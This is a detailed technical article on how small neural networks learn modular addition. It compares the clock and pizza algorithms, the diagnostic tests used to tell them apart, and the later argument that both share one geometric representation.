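He and colleagues explain why each unit ends up with a single frequency and a doubled phase by following it from the start of training, when its weights are small and contain every frequency. At this stage, the frequencies in a unit grow independently. For each frequency, the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, turns the output phase towards twice the input phase. A frequency's weights grow faster as its phases approach this doubling rule and as the weights themselves get larger, and this feedback lets one frequency outgrow the rest. If all frequencies start at the same size, the one whose phases start closest to the doubling rule is very likely to dominate. They prove these results for squared units trained on all pairs. ReLU units behave similarly in experiments, except that small amounts of other frequencies appear at multiples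 of the main one, and the paper calculates that these amounts shrink as the inverse square of the multiple.

When He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs with weight decay, it first memorised those pairs using noisy waves, and the decay then removed most of the weaker frequencies. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that in a network with just one ReLU unit, trained on every pair without weight decay, the unit need not settle on one frequency. Single frequencies therefore depend on the training conditions and are not a general consequence of learning modular addition. This doesn't refute He and colleagues' account, which concerns the early training of wide networks.

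## Inputs on opposite sides of the circle: the failure and its repairs

The pizza algorithm cannot add an antipodal pair, two residues on opposite sides of a circle, because their average is the centre whatever their sum. With p = 12 and k = 1, there are six such pairs, including the 10 and 4 of the earlier example:

| Pair | 0, 6 | 1, 7 | 2, 8 | 3, 9 | 4, 10 | 5, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
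| Sum | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The hidden layer receives the same input for all six pairs, so it produces the same logits for all of them, and these can be correct for at most one pair.

If p is odd, no two residues are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. At p = 59, 118 of the 3,481 ordered pairs are 29 or 30 steps apart and have a distance factor of 0.027. Another 118 pairs have a factor of 0.080. When the two residues are equal, the right answer scores 1 − cos(2π/59), or 0.0057, higher than its neighbour. For the pairs with a factor of 0.027, the gap is only 0.00015. With a multiplier of 50, the odds of the right answer over its neighbour would then be 1.008 to 1.

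A single circle produces a weak signal for opposite residues, and its neighbouring answers are too close together to separate well for any pair of inputs. Even equal residues would get odds of only 1.3 to 1.

Zhong and colleagues reduced trained networks to one circle by keeping only two principal components of the embedding and leaving all other weights unchanged. Their constant-attention network then answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The accuracy of their learned-attention network, reduced in the same way, did not depend on a − b. When they kept three circles, the constant-attention network reached 91.4% and the learned-attention network reached 100%.

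### Adding circles of other frequencies

Two residues a and b are nearly opposite on the circle of frequency k when k(a − b) mod p is close to p/2. This happens at a different a − b for each circle. Yip and colleagues' main network has p = 59 and key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. On those circles, the residues closest to opposite differ by 27, 18, 7 and 4 respectively.

The table gives the distance factor on each circle for these differences and two others. The last column shows how far the right answer's score is above the best wrong answer's, assuming that all four circles have equal weight and follow the pizza formula exactly.

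| a − b | k = 12 | k = 18 | k = 21 | k = 22 | Sum of factors | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.87 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 1.51 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 1.41 | 0.44 |
| 18 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 2.08 | 0.44 |

With four circles, the sum of the factors is at least 1.41 for every difference, and the lead is at least 0.34. The smallest lead on a single circle is 0.00015, so using four circles makes the smallest lead more than 2,000 times larger.

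Most of that gain comes from separating the answers. The top row has no distance factor, and its lead of 2.11 is about 370 times the 0.0057 of a single circle. The highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 19. Its cosines are 0.66, 0.29, 0.08 and 0.86, which add up to 1.89, against 4 for the right answer. The next highest is off by 3 and scores 2.26 less than the right answer.

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* proves that a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough, so even a large modulus needs few circles. This is plausible because, if the frequencies are random, each circle contributes the cosine of a random angle for a given wrong answer, and the probability that all of these cosines are close to 1 falls exponentially with the number of circles. There are only p − 1 wrong answers to rule out, so the number of circles can grow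 as slowly as log p. The paper also reports that clock and pizza architectures follow the same logarithmic scaling in experiments, with nearly identical constants, so the distance factor seems to add little to the number of frequencies a network needs.

The leads are still uneven. In the table, the lead for residues that differ by 4 is a sixth of the lead for equal residues. More circles would make them more even, but a network can also correct each circle separately.

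### A companion circle at twice the frequency

If two angles differ by half a turn, doubling both makes them differ by a full turn. Residues opposite each other on the circle of frequency k are therefore at the same point on the circle of frequency 2k, where their average has length 1.

For 10 + 4 at p = 12, the inputs are at 300 and 120 degrees on the circle of frequency 1. On the circle of frequency 2, both are at 240 degrees, and so is their average. The right answer, 2, is at 60 degrees on the original circle, which is exactly opposite 240. Output weights with a minus sign rotate the average by 180 degrees and give answer 2 the highest score.

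In general, the average of the two points on the circle of frequency 2k is

cos(w_k(a − b)) × (cos(w_k(a + b)), sin(w_k(a + b))).

Its direction is already the full angle of the sum, up to a half turn. Averaging halves the angle, but the frequency was doubled beforehand. No ReLU has to double anything, and a linear path can compare this average with the candidates' positions on the circle of frequency k. With the minus sign, the logit is

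−cos(w_k(a − b)) × cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues call this an accompanying pizza. In their constant-attention network, one main circle has frequency 3, and its companion has frequency 6. Residues that differ by 10 are 30 steps apart on the main circle, nearly opposite each other, but only one step apart on the companion.

The companion's factor, −cos(w_k(a − b)), is 1 for opposite residues but −1 for equal ones, so the companion only moves confidence from close pairs to distant ones. The companion is the same linear correction that removes the distance factor in Huang and Li's construction.

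The network's embedding contained three main circles, each with a companion. To test the formula, Zhong and colleagues kept one companion at a time and compared the network's logits with the formula's values for every a, b and c. The formula explained 97.2% to 97.7% of the variance. This is good evidence about what the companions compute, but it doesn't show how much the intact network relies on them.

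### How much the companion circles matter

The accuracies that Zhong and colleagues report for different parts of the embedding look inconsistent at first:

| Part of the embedding kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One main circle | 32.8% |
| Three main circles, as the first six principal components | 91.4% |
| Three main circles, according to a footnote | 99.7% |
| Three companions | 16.7% |
| All six circles | 100% |

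The footnote gives 99.7% as the accuracy of the three main circles, but an appendix describes the same figure as the result of removing the companions from the trained network, which would leave the embedding's small remaining components in place. The 91.4% comes from keeping only six components, which removes those small ones too. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two figures, but the small components are the most likely reason for it.

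On this reading, the companions' importance depends on which other components are kept. If only the main circles remain, adding the companions corrects the last 8.6% of pairs, or about 300. If the small components are also kept, the companions correct only 0.3%, or about ten pairs. The small components must therefore correct many of the same pairs, though Zhong and colleagues do not say what these components compute.

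They suggest that the companions matter more during training. They conjecture that the main circles develop first, the companions then form to compensate for antipodal pairs, and weight decay later reduces the network's use of them. As evidence, they examined a constant-attention transformer after 600 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 20,000 in their full runs. They found a pattern resembling a companion circle, and removing it lowered the accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. That drop is larger than in the finished network, as the conjecture predicts. But a single snapshot can't show that the companion formed after the main circles or that weight decay made it less important.

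Accuracy is also a crude measure here, because a correction can lower the loss without changing any answer. For example, it might raise the odds of the correct answer for a nearly opposite pair from 10:1 to 1,000,000:1. Seeing that effect requires looking at the logits.

### A second frequency in each hidden unit

Yip and colleagues found the same correction in the weights of individual hidden units. Besides the wave at its dominant frequency k, a unit's input weights contain smaller waves, and in their main network the largest smaller wave is almost always at 2k. It is at 24 for units of frequency 12, and at 15, the reflection of 44, for units of frequency 22. About 84% of units across their 151 networks follow this pattern.

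The phase of the second wave is also regular. If the main wave has phase φ, the second has phase 2φ + 180°. With m = w_k(a + b)/2 and d = w_k(a − b)/2 as before, the unit's pre-activation is proportional to

cos d·cos(m − φ) − β·cos 2d·cos(2m − 2φ),

where β is the size of the second wave relative to the first. The minus sign comes from the extra 180 degrees.

The two halves of the ReLU treat this second wave differently. The linear half passes it on with its frequency unchanged. The wave already contains 2φ, which matches the unit's output phase, so it does not cancel when the network adds up units with evenly spread phases. For the second wave alone, the integral over a full turn is

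−(π/2)·β·cos(w_k(a − b))·cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

This is the companion formula multiplied by a constant. The absolute-value half adds nothing to this integral because |cos(2m − 2φ)| contains only a constant and waves at 4φ, 8φ and so on, which all cancel.

In a trained unit, the absolute-value half of the ReLU therefore doubles the angle, and the linear half, which would otherwise cancel, corrects the result.

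A small second wave is enough because the constant in front of the linear half's integral is π/2, compared with 2/3 for the main wave. If β is 0.15, the second wave accounts for 2.2% of the variance in the pre-activation, which fits the finding that most units have more than 96% at their main frequency. Yet for opposite residues, the second wave gives the right answer a score of 0.236, about a third of the 0.667 that the main wave gives it for equal residues.

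Some units also have a sizeable third component. In units of frequency 12, it is at frequency 36, three times their own, and its phase is close to 3φ + 180°. Its linear half cancels when summed over units with evenly spread phases, because 3φ doesn't match the output phase. The third component may be a by-product of an embedding that already contains frequency 36 for the units of frequency 18, as twice their frequency. Yip and colleagues found no pattern in the fourth-largest components.

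### How the correction flattens the distance factor

Write x for cos(w_k(a − b)/2), the distance factor with its sign. Since cos(w_k(a − b)) = 2x² − 1, adding the two contributions gives logits of

[C|x| + D(2x² − 1)] × cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

with C = 2/3 and D = −(π/2)β. Expanding the bracket shows what the correction does:

C|x| + 2Dx² − D.

As D is negative, the last term raises the multiplier by the same amount for every pair. The middle term takes some of this back, and takes the most from close pairs. The two cancel when |x| is 0.707, which means that the residues are a quarter turn apart. Pairs farther apart than that gain confidence, and closer pairs lose it. (Yip and colleagues print 2D² instead of 2D in the middle term, which makes it look as if it helps every pair.)

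Simple addition is only an approximation, because the ReLU acts on the sum of the two waves and not on each wave separately. Yip and colleagues write down the integral for the combined pre-activation and show that it is always a function of a − b multiplied by cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The second wave therefore cannot move the peak away from the right answer, although too large a β would turn the multiplier negative for equal residues. They do not evaluate the integral, but it is easy to calculate for a particular β. With β = 0.15, the multipliers are:

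| Distance factor | Main wave only | Simple sum | Exact integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.298 | 0.234 |
| 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.451 | 0.440 |
| 0.707 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.431 | 0.409 |

The simple sum overestimates the multiplier for nearly opposite pairs, but it has the right shape. Adding the second wave keeps the multiplier from falling to zero, and the largest multiplier is then only twice the smallest.

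The correction also works together with the other circles. In the four-circle example, residues that differ by 4 had the smallest lead, 0.34. If every unit has a second wave with β = 0.15 and the main wave keeps its strength, this lead rises to about 1.0, and the lead for equal residues falls from 2.11 to about 1.3. Larger output weights can make up for that loss because they scale every lead by the same factor.

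### Why the clock formula fits a pizza network

This flattening explains an odd result. Yip and colleagues fitted the clock and pizza formulas to the logits of their main network, whose constant attention cannot multiply the two inputs. They expected the pizza formula to fit better. They then repeated the fits using only what the absolute-value halves of the ReLUs contribute to the logits. The R² values, which give the share of variance that each formula explains, were:

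| Logits fitted | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logits | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Absolute-value halves only | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The absolute-value halves run the pizza algorithm almost perfectly. The linear halves add a small correction that cancels much of the dependence on a − b, which brings the complete logits closer to the clock formula. The path around the MLP does not cause this shift, since Yip and colleagues got similar values for the complete logits when they left it out.

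For one circle with only the main wave, the pizza formula would fit perfectly and the clock formula would have an R² of 0.81. Adding a second wave with β = 0.15, about 2% of a unit's input, reverses which formula fits better. The exact multipliers then predict an R² of about 0.97 for the clock and 0.89 for the pizza, close to the measured 0.98 and 0.86.

Yip and colleagues point out that the network would still work with only the absolute-value halves. The second wave makes the answers more confident, which is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' finding that removing the companion circles had little effect on accuracy.

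A pizza circuit with a linear correction should produce both papers' logit results, although they seem to disagree. Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula fits their constant-attention network much better than the clock formula does, but they isolated each main circle before fitting the formulas, which removed its companion and therefore the correction. Yip and colleagues fitted the logits of the intact network, which kept the correction.

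The correction may also be stronger in some networks than in others. Zhong and colleagues set the weight decay to 2, whereas Yip and colleagues used 0.01. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that weight decay makes the companions less important. If so, the correction should be stronger in the networks that Yip and colleagues trained. Neither paper tests this by varying the weight decay.

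## Testing whether a trained network behaves as a clock or a pizza

Zhong and colleagues devised three tests of whether a trained network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in the two embeddings. Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the distance between the residues. Circle isolation reduces the network to one circle and compares its logits with the two algorithms' formulas.

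They tried the tests on two one-layer ReLU transformers trained at p = 59, each with 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 hidden units. Model A has constant attention and Model B has learned attention. Model A is the pizza and Model B is the clock. (The opening sentence of the paper's fourth section swaps these labels, but the rest of the paper has them this way round.)

### Gradient symmetricity

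The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding lists how fast the logit changes as each entry of the embedding increases. For given a, b and c, the test takes the gradient of the logit for c with respect to the embedding of a, and then with respect to the embedding of b. It calculates the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and averages this over many triples:

gradient symmetricity = average over (a, b, c) of cos(angle between ∂logit/∂E(a) and ∂logit/∂E(b))

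Here E(a) is the embedding of a. The score can range from −1 to 1.

The pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either one has the same effect. The two gradients are identical and the score is 1.

For the clock on one circle, the logit is

(x_a·x_b − y_a·y_b)·x_c + (x_a·y_b + y_a·x_b)·y_c.

Its gradient with respect to (x_a, y_a) is a unit vector at angle w_k(c − b), and its gradient with respect to (x_b, y_b) is a unit vector at angle w_k(c − a). The cosine similarity of the two gradients is cos(w_k(a − b)). For 8 + 6 = 2 at p = 12, the gradients are at 240 and 180 degrees, so their similarity is 0.5. The similarity is 1 when a and b are equal, −1 when they are opposite on the circle, and 0 on average over all pairs.

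The clock's gradients for the two inputs differ, even though swapping a and b leaves its logits unchanged. So a low score doesn't mean the network treats a + b and b + a differently.

Model A scores 99.37% and Model B scores 33.36%. Model A probably falls short of 100% because this transformer reads its answer at the position of b, where a path around the attention layer adds an extra copy of b's embedding.

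Model B's score is far below 1 but well above the clock's 0. Zhong and colleagues averaged over only 100 random triples, but the typical sampling error for a pure clock would still be at most 0.07, so chance cannot explain the difference, and Model B is not a textbook clock. Similarly, in the transformer Nanda and colleagues studied, attention formed products at only two of the five key frequencies.

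A score well below 1 shows that the network's logits depend on more than the sum of the embeddings. A score near 1 rules out the multiplication that defines the clock, but it doesn't prove that the logits contain the distance factor. For example, Huang and Li's construction uses ReLUs to approximate squares. It takes only the sum of its two inputs, so it would score 1, yet its logits approximate the clock formula.

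### Distance irrelevance

The second score uses only the logit of the right answer, L(a, b). At c = a + b, the factor cos(w_k(a + b − c)) is 1 in both formulas, which leaves the pizza's distance factor by itself. The test groups the pairs by their difference d = a − b, calculates the standard deviation of L within each group, and averages the results over the p groups. It then divides by the standard deviation over all pairs:

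distance irrelevance = (average over d of the standard deviation of L among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation of L over all pairs)

In a pure pizza, L depends only on a − b, even if the network has several circles. Every group then has a standard deviation of 0, so the score is 0.

In a pure clock, L is the same for every pair, so the formula gives 0/0 and the score is undefined. A trained clock is imperfect, so its correct logits vary a little. If that variation is unrelated to a − b, the spread within each group is about as large as the overall spread, and the score is near 1.

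Model A scores 0.17 and Model B scores 0.85. Squaring a score gives a rough idea of how much of the variance in the correct logits is unrelated to distance. By this reckoning, distance accounts for at most 97% of the variance in Model A and at most 28% in Model B. (These figures are exact if every group has the same spread.)

Since the score is a ratio, it doesn't measure how strongly the logits depend on distance. A network whose correct logits vary by a thousandth of their size scores 0 if all of that variation comes from differences in a − b, while a network with a strong distance factor can score 0.5 if its logits are also noisy.

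The correction from secondary frequencies can also change the score. When the second wave is 15% of the size of the main one, as in the previous section's example, the spread due to distance shrinks to about 35% of its original size. If the other variation stayed the same, a score of 0.17 would rise to about 0.44, even though the absolute-value halves of the ReLUs would still use the pizza algorithm.

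Zhong and colleagues report that pizzas typically score from 0 to 0.4 and clocks from 0.4 to 1. But when they draw the boundary between the two algorithms, they count every network below 0.6 as a pizza. They would therefore count a network that scores 0.5 as a pizza, even though its score is in the typical range for clocks.

When the two scores conflict, "The Clock and the Pizza" uses distance irrelevance to decide whether a network is a pizza and gradient symmetricity only to rule out the clock. In the paper's main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity close to 1, so the scores seldom conflicted for these networks.

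### Circle isolation

The third test looks at one circle at a time, using the reduction to two principal components described in the previous section. The reduced network produces logits for every a, b and c, which at p = 59 makes 205,379 values. The final step is to calculate how much of their variance each formula explains. For Model A, the results were:

| Frequency of the circle | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
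|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

Each circle of Model A fits the pizza formula almost perfectly. The clock formula also explains 75% of the variance, but it would explain about 81% even in a perfect pizza, so a pizza should produce a figure of 75% to 80%. The 75% is therefore not evidence that Model A is partly a clock.

Zhong and colleagues publish this comparison only for Model A. For Model B, they plot the correct logits, which vary with a + b, a pattern that neither formula predicts. They conjecture that Model B computes the point for a + b almost without error, so that all pairs with the same sum give the same point, but that a single circle scores the candidates imperfectly. Variation with a + b pushes distance irrelevance towards 1, because every group of pairs with the same difference contains every possible sum.

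Isolating a circle also removes its companion, so the test shows what one circle computes by itself, which can differ from its effect in the intact network.

The test also needs principal components that separate the circles cleanly. If a pair of components mixes two circles, neither formula will fit well.

Here are the three tests side by side, with the values that each algorithm predicts:

| Test | Pure clock | Pure pizza | Model A | Model B |
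|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.334 |
| Distance irrelevance | Undefined; near 1 with unrelated noise | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| One circle: variance explained by the clock formula | 100% | 81% | 75% | Not given |
| One circle: variance explained by the pizza formula | 81% | 100% | 99% | Not given |

### Clock-like scores without attention

Zhong and colleagues also trained several networks without an attention layer. Model α adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through one ReLU layer. Model δ concatenates the embeddings instead, so each hidden unit has separate weights for a and b. This change had a large effect on distance irrelevance, which was generally very high in Model δ, in the range they associate with the clock.

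Nothing in Model δ can multiply the inputs before they reach the ReLUs. A simpler explanation for its high scores is that units with separate phases for a and b can remove the distance factor by themselves. Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles of one such network, described the logits as similar but not identical to the clock's, and left these networks for future work.

Gradient symmetricity doesn't distinguish Model δ from a clock either. In a wide ReLU layer with independent phases, the gradient with respect to E(a) is some vector rotated by w_k·a, and the gradient with respect to E(b) is the same vector rotated by w_k·b. The angle between them is w_k(a − b), so, as in the clock, the similarity is cos(w_k(a − b)) for every triple and the average is 0.

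Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues confirmed this pattern in trained networks, using every triple at p = 59 instead of a sample of 100. MLPs that concatenated the embeddings had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, and MLPs that added them had the reverse. Transformers with learned attention fell across a wide range in between. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two scores only detect whether a unit's phases for a and b differ. This is part of their case against treating the clock and the pizza as separate mechanisms.

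Separate embeddings alone do not produce the effect. Zhong and colleagues trained a version of Model α that used different embedding matrices for a and b but still added the results, and it behaved much like the original. When they made the same change in transformers, the circles for the two inputs in one of them were rotated relative to each other, so the correct answer's logit was highest at a fixed nonzero difference between a and b instead of at a = b. Distance irrelevance still identifies such a network as a pizza, because its correct logits still depend on a − b.

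### Varying the attention and the width

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with attention between the two extremes. They replaced each attention matrix M with

M′ = α·M + (1 − α)·J,

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. At α = 1 the network has normal attention, as in Model B, and at α = 0 it has constant attention, as in Model A. Yip and colleagues state this scale in reverse, with 0 for normal attention and 1 for constant attention. The original direction is also the one used by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

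Lowering α weakens the products that attention can form. With the near-linear attention weights that Nanda and colleagues found, a head's output contains 1 − α/2 times the sum of the two values, plus α times the product terms. Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 therefore cuts the products to a third of their former size relative to the sum. The network can compensate with larger weights, but weight decay penalizes them.

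One set of runs fixed the width (the number of entries in an embedding) at 128 and drew the attention rate α at random between 0 and 1. Another set also varied the width from 32 to 512. The number of hidden units was always four times the width. At width 128, networks with low attention rates were mostly pizzas and those with high rates were mostly clocks, with a clear transition between them. The transition moved to higher attention rates as the width increased, and the boundary was nearly straight.

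Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network helps its linear layers more than its attention, because each attention weight remains a single number however long the embeddings are. This is plausible, but the experiment varied the embeddings, the heads and the hidden layer together, so it can't show which of them moved the boundary. The plots also include only networks that reached 100% validation accuracy and passed the circularity test. Most of the one-layer transformers failed that test, so the boundary applies to only a minority of them.

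The same pattern appeared in networks that used GELU, a smoother activation function, instead of ReLU, and in networks whose input included an equals sign.

If the boundary keeps rising, a wide enough network should learn a pizza even with full attention. Zhong and colleagues tested this at width 1,024 with α = 1. After several tries, they obtained a circular network with gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and distance irrelevance of 0.156. Both scores are slightly more pizza-like than Model A's, although this network was free to learn any attention pattern. Learned attention therefore doesn't guarantee a clock, though one success after several tries doesn't establish how common such networks are.

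Some later papers assign the labels by architecture, so they can mislead. McCracken and colleagues, for example, call the transformers with α = 0 pizzas and those with α = 1 clocks. Under that convention, the width-1,024 network would be a clock even though its scores are those of a pizza.

The result can also depend on how long the network has trained. Zhong and colleagues plotted the logits of a network with full attention at several stages of training and found a pizza-like pattern early on that gradually disappeared. They show this for a single run and judge it by eye, so it doesn't establish that clocks generally begin as pizzas. But a network that has only just reached full accuracy may get a different label than it would thousands of epochs later.

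### Networks that mix the two

Because the change between the two algorithms is gradual, Zhong and colleagues suggested that some networks are hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas. The two scores describe such a network poorly because each reduces the whole network to one number.

A noiseless network can have one pure clock circle and one pure pizza circle whose logits have the same multiplier. The clock circle then adds the same amount to every correct logit, so all the variation in the correct logits comes from the pizza circle and depends only on a − b. Distance irrelevance is therefore 0, as it is for a pure pizza, but gradient symmetricity is about 0.37, which rules out a pure pizza. Under the rule that distance irrelevance decides the classification, this network counts as a pizza, even though one of its two circles is a clock.

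Model B's gradient symmetricity of 0.33 is close to this value, but many different combinations of circuits can produce the same average gradient similarity, so the match doesn't show that Model B is such a hybrid. A pizza circle as strong as the clock circle would make the correct logits depend on distance, and Model B's high distance irrelevance suggests that most of the variation in those logits comes from something other than distance.

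Circle isolation works better for hybrids because it gives a separate result for each frequency. In this example, the pizza formula would explain all the variance on one circle and 81% on the other, and the clock formula would do the reverse.

### What to report

A careful analyst should report what the logits depend on and keep that separate from any claim about the circuit that produces them. Each claim needs its own evidence:

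| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The logits depend only on the summed embeddings | The architecture allows nothing else, or the two gradients agree on every triple |
| A circle's logits contain the distance factor | With that circle isolated, the pizza formula explains nearly all the variance and the clock formula about 80% or less |
| The complete network is equally confident at all distances | The correct logits of the intact network, plotted against a − b |
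| Attention multiplies the inputs | The products appear in the attention output, and fixing the attention weights at their averages removes them |

The report should also include whether the network adds or concatenates the embeddings, the attention rate and which direction its scale runs, and how long training lasted. If the study covers many networks, it should include how many failed the circularity test. Calculating both scores over all pairs and triples takes little compute at these sizes, so there is little reason to sample. The scores themselves are more useful than a label based on a cut-off of 0.4 or 0.6.

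The evidence indicates that Model A has three main circles and that each one, when isolated, produces logits with the distance factor. For Model B, the published scores show that the logits are not a function of the summed embeddings and that the correct logits depend only weakly on distance. Attributing this to multiplication in the attention heads would require measuring the products at each frequency, as Nanda and colleagues did for their network.

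## The argument that clock and pizza are one representation

Zhong and colleagues presented the clock and the pizza as different algorithms that similar networks learn from the same data. Their paper became a well-known counterexample to the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. If the hypothesis is false, understanding one network may not help researchers understand another trained on the same task.

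A group based mainly at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal has challenged the counterexample. McCracken and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) argue that all these networks run one abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (ICLR 2026) go further, arguing that clock and pizza networks also represent their inputs in the same way. *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, words the claim most boldly, calling the two circuits "topologically and geometrically equivalent".

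### Simple neurons

The argument starts from a model of one hidden unit, the simple neuron. Its pre-activation is

cos(w_k a + φ_L) + cos(w_k b + φ_R).

The unit adds two waves of the same frequency, one a function of a and the other a function of b. (These papers write phases with plus signs, so the waves peak at −φ_L and −φ_R.) The formula contains no product of a function of a and a function of b.

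A network with constant attention can hardly avoid using simple units, because its hidden layer receives only the sum of two embeddings. With learned attention, the hidden layer can receive products, so we need experiments to find out whether its units are simple.

McCracken and colleagues fitted simple neurons to the pre-activations of trained networks, then replaced the units with their fits. They tested a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten random seeds per combination. In MLPs with one to four hidden layers, sums of simple neurons could replace the units in every layer, and accuracy stayed at 100% over much of the grid. In transformers, the fit was very good in the first hidden layer, but fitting later layers also required terms such as cos(w_k(a + b)). The fits improved with width. In 500 networks of each architecture at each of four widths, from 512 to about 16,000 units,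 the secondary frequencies became weaker as width increased.

McCracken and colleagues fitted the input of each first-layer unit, while Nanda and colleagues fitted its output, which they described with products of sines and cosines. Applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products, so the two descriptions can both fit the same network well, even though they seem to contradict each other.

### The disc and torus theorem

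List the pre-activations of one frequency cluster in a table with a row for each of the p² pairs and a column for each unit. The addition formula turns any simple neuron into a weighted sum of four quantities:

cos φ_L·cos w_k a − sin φ_L·sin w_k a + cos φ_R·cos w_k b − sin φ_R·sin w_k b.

However many units the cluster has, its columns are all mixtures of these four, so the rank of the table (the number of independent columns) is at most 4. If φ_L = φ_R = φ in every unit, the four quantities merge into two:

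cos φ·(cos w_k a + cos w_k b) − sin φ·(sin w_k a + sin w_k b).

The rank is then 2, and the two quantities are the coordinates of the sum of the two points. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved this. Equal phases give the disc, and independent phases give the torus, the surface of a doughnut, where two separate angles specify each point.

Adding the cosines and adding the sines turns the torus into the disc, so the disc is a linear projection of the torus. With p = 12 and k = 1:

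| Pair | Torus coordinates | Disc coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 6 | (−0.5, −0.866, −1, 0) | (−1.5, −0.866) |
| 10, 4 | (0.5, −0.866, −0.5, 0.866) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 6 | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The projection from the torus to the disc loses information. The pairs (10, 4) and (0, 6) are different points on the torus, but both land at the centre of the disc, which is why the pizza fails on antipodal pairs.

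The theorem as printed has two small errors, neither of which affects the algebra above. It assumes that the pairs of phases spread over a region of positive area, but pairs of equal phases all lie on a line. It also allows clusters of two units, but a rank of 4 requires at least four units. A more practical limitation is that the rank is 4 whenever the phases in a cluster differ irregularly, even if the differences are so small that the disc still describes the cluster well.

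The share of the cluster's variance that lies outside the disc's plane is more informative. If δ is the difference between a unit's two phases, and is positive as often as negative, this share is the average of sin²(δ/2). When the phases are independent, the average is one half, and four components each have 25% of the variance. For the share to be 1%, the typical difference must be about 11 degrees.

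### Discs in a network labelled a clock

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published as their main examples, Model A (the pizza) and Model B (the clock). They took one frequency cluster from each and calculated the principal components of its pre-activations. In both, two components explained more than 99% of the variance and the points filled a disc. An MLP that adds its embeddings gave the same result. In an MLP that concatenates them, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected if the phases are independent.

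The shape of Model B's cluster is stronger evidence here than the 99% of variance explained by two components. If a pure clock fed the hidden layer, each pre-activation would be a wave in a + b, so two components would explain all the variance. But the points would lie on a circle, and all pairs with the same answer would share a point. Model B's points fill the inside of the circle, and its units' combined response is strongest when a and b are close.

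To check the shapes in many networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues counted their holes. Betti numbers record how many separate pieces a shape has, how many loops and how many enclosed hollows:

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Hollows | Expected when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 | both inputs share a phase |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 | the angles are already added |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 | the phases are independent |

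A finite set of points has no loops, so they used persistent homology, which joins points closer than some distance, then increases that distance and records which holes persist. Each cluster supplied 3,481 points, one for each input pair at p = 59. They trained 100 networks of each kind, with one, two or three hidden layers. In the first layer, the adding MLPs and both kinds of transformer mostly produced discs, while the concatenating MLPs produced tori. From the second layer on, the adding MLPs and the transformers produced discs or circles, and the concatenating MLPs produced circles.

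The method has trouble detecting small holes. Some logits came out as discs, but every one the researchers checked by hand had a small hole. This weakness can't explain the first-layer discs, since a clock's circle has the largest hole possible, but it could hide a mixture of disc and circle.

### How alike the two kinds of transformer are

Phases can be compared across far more networks than shapes can. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 one-hidden-layer networks of each of the four architectures and recorded the pair of residues (a, b) that activates each unit most. For a unit with equal phases, that pair has a = b. In the adding MLPs, the recorded pairs lay exactly on the diagonal a = b. In the transformers, they spread a little to either side of it, somewhat more with learned attention, and in the concatenating MLPs they spread widely.

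The paper compares the architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero if they are identical. The table gives the distances from the constant-attention transformers to the other three architectures, including distances for the two older scores:

| What is compared | To learned attention | To adding MLPs | To concatenating MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
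| Pair with the strongest response | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.199 |
| Distance of that pair from a = b | 0.071 | 0.303 | 0.632 |
| Distance of the response's centre of mass from a = b | 0.052 | 0.773 | 0.702 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.211 | 0.774 | 1.244 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.773 | 1.276 | 1.380 |

The two kinds of transformer are very close in the first three rows, which describe the phases. This is the best evidence that learned attention usually leaves the first layer's geometry almost unchanged. Gradient symmetricity, however, clearly separates the two kinds, though not in every network, and the paper's own table labels the difference "extremely strong".

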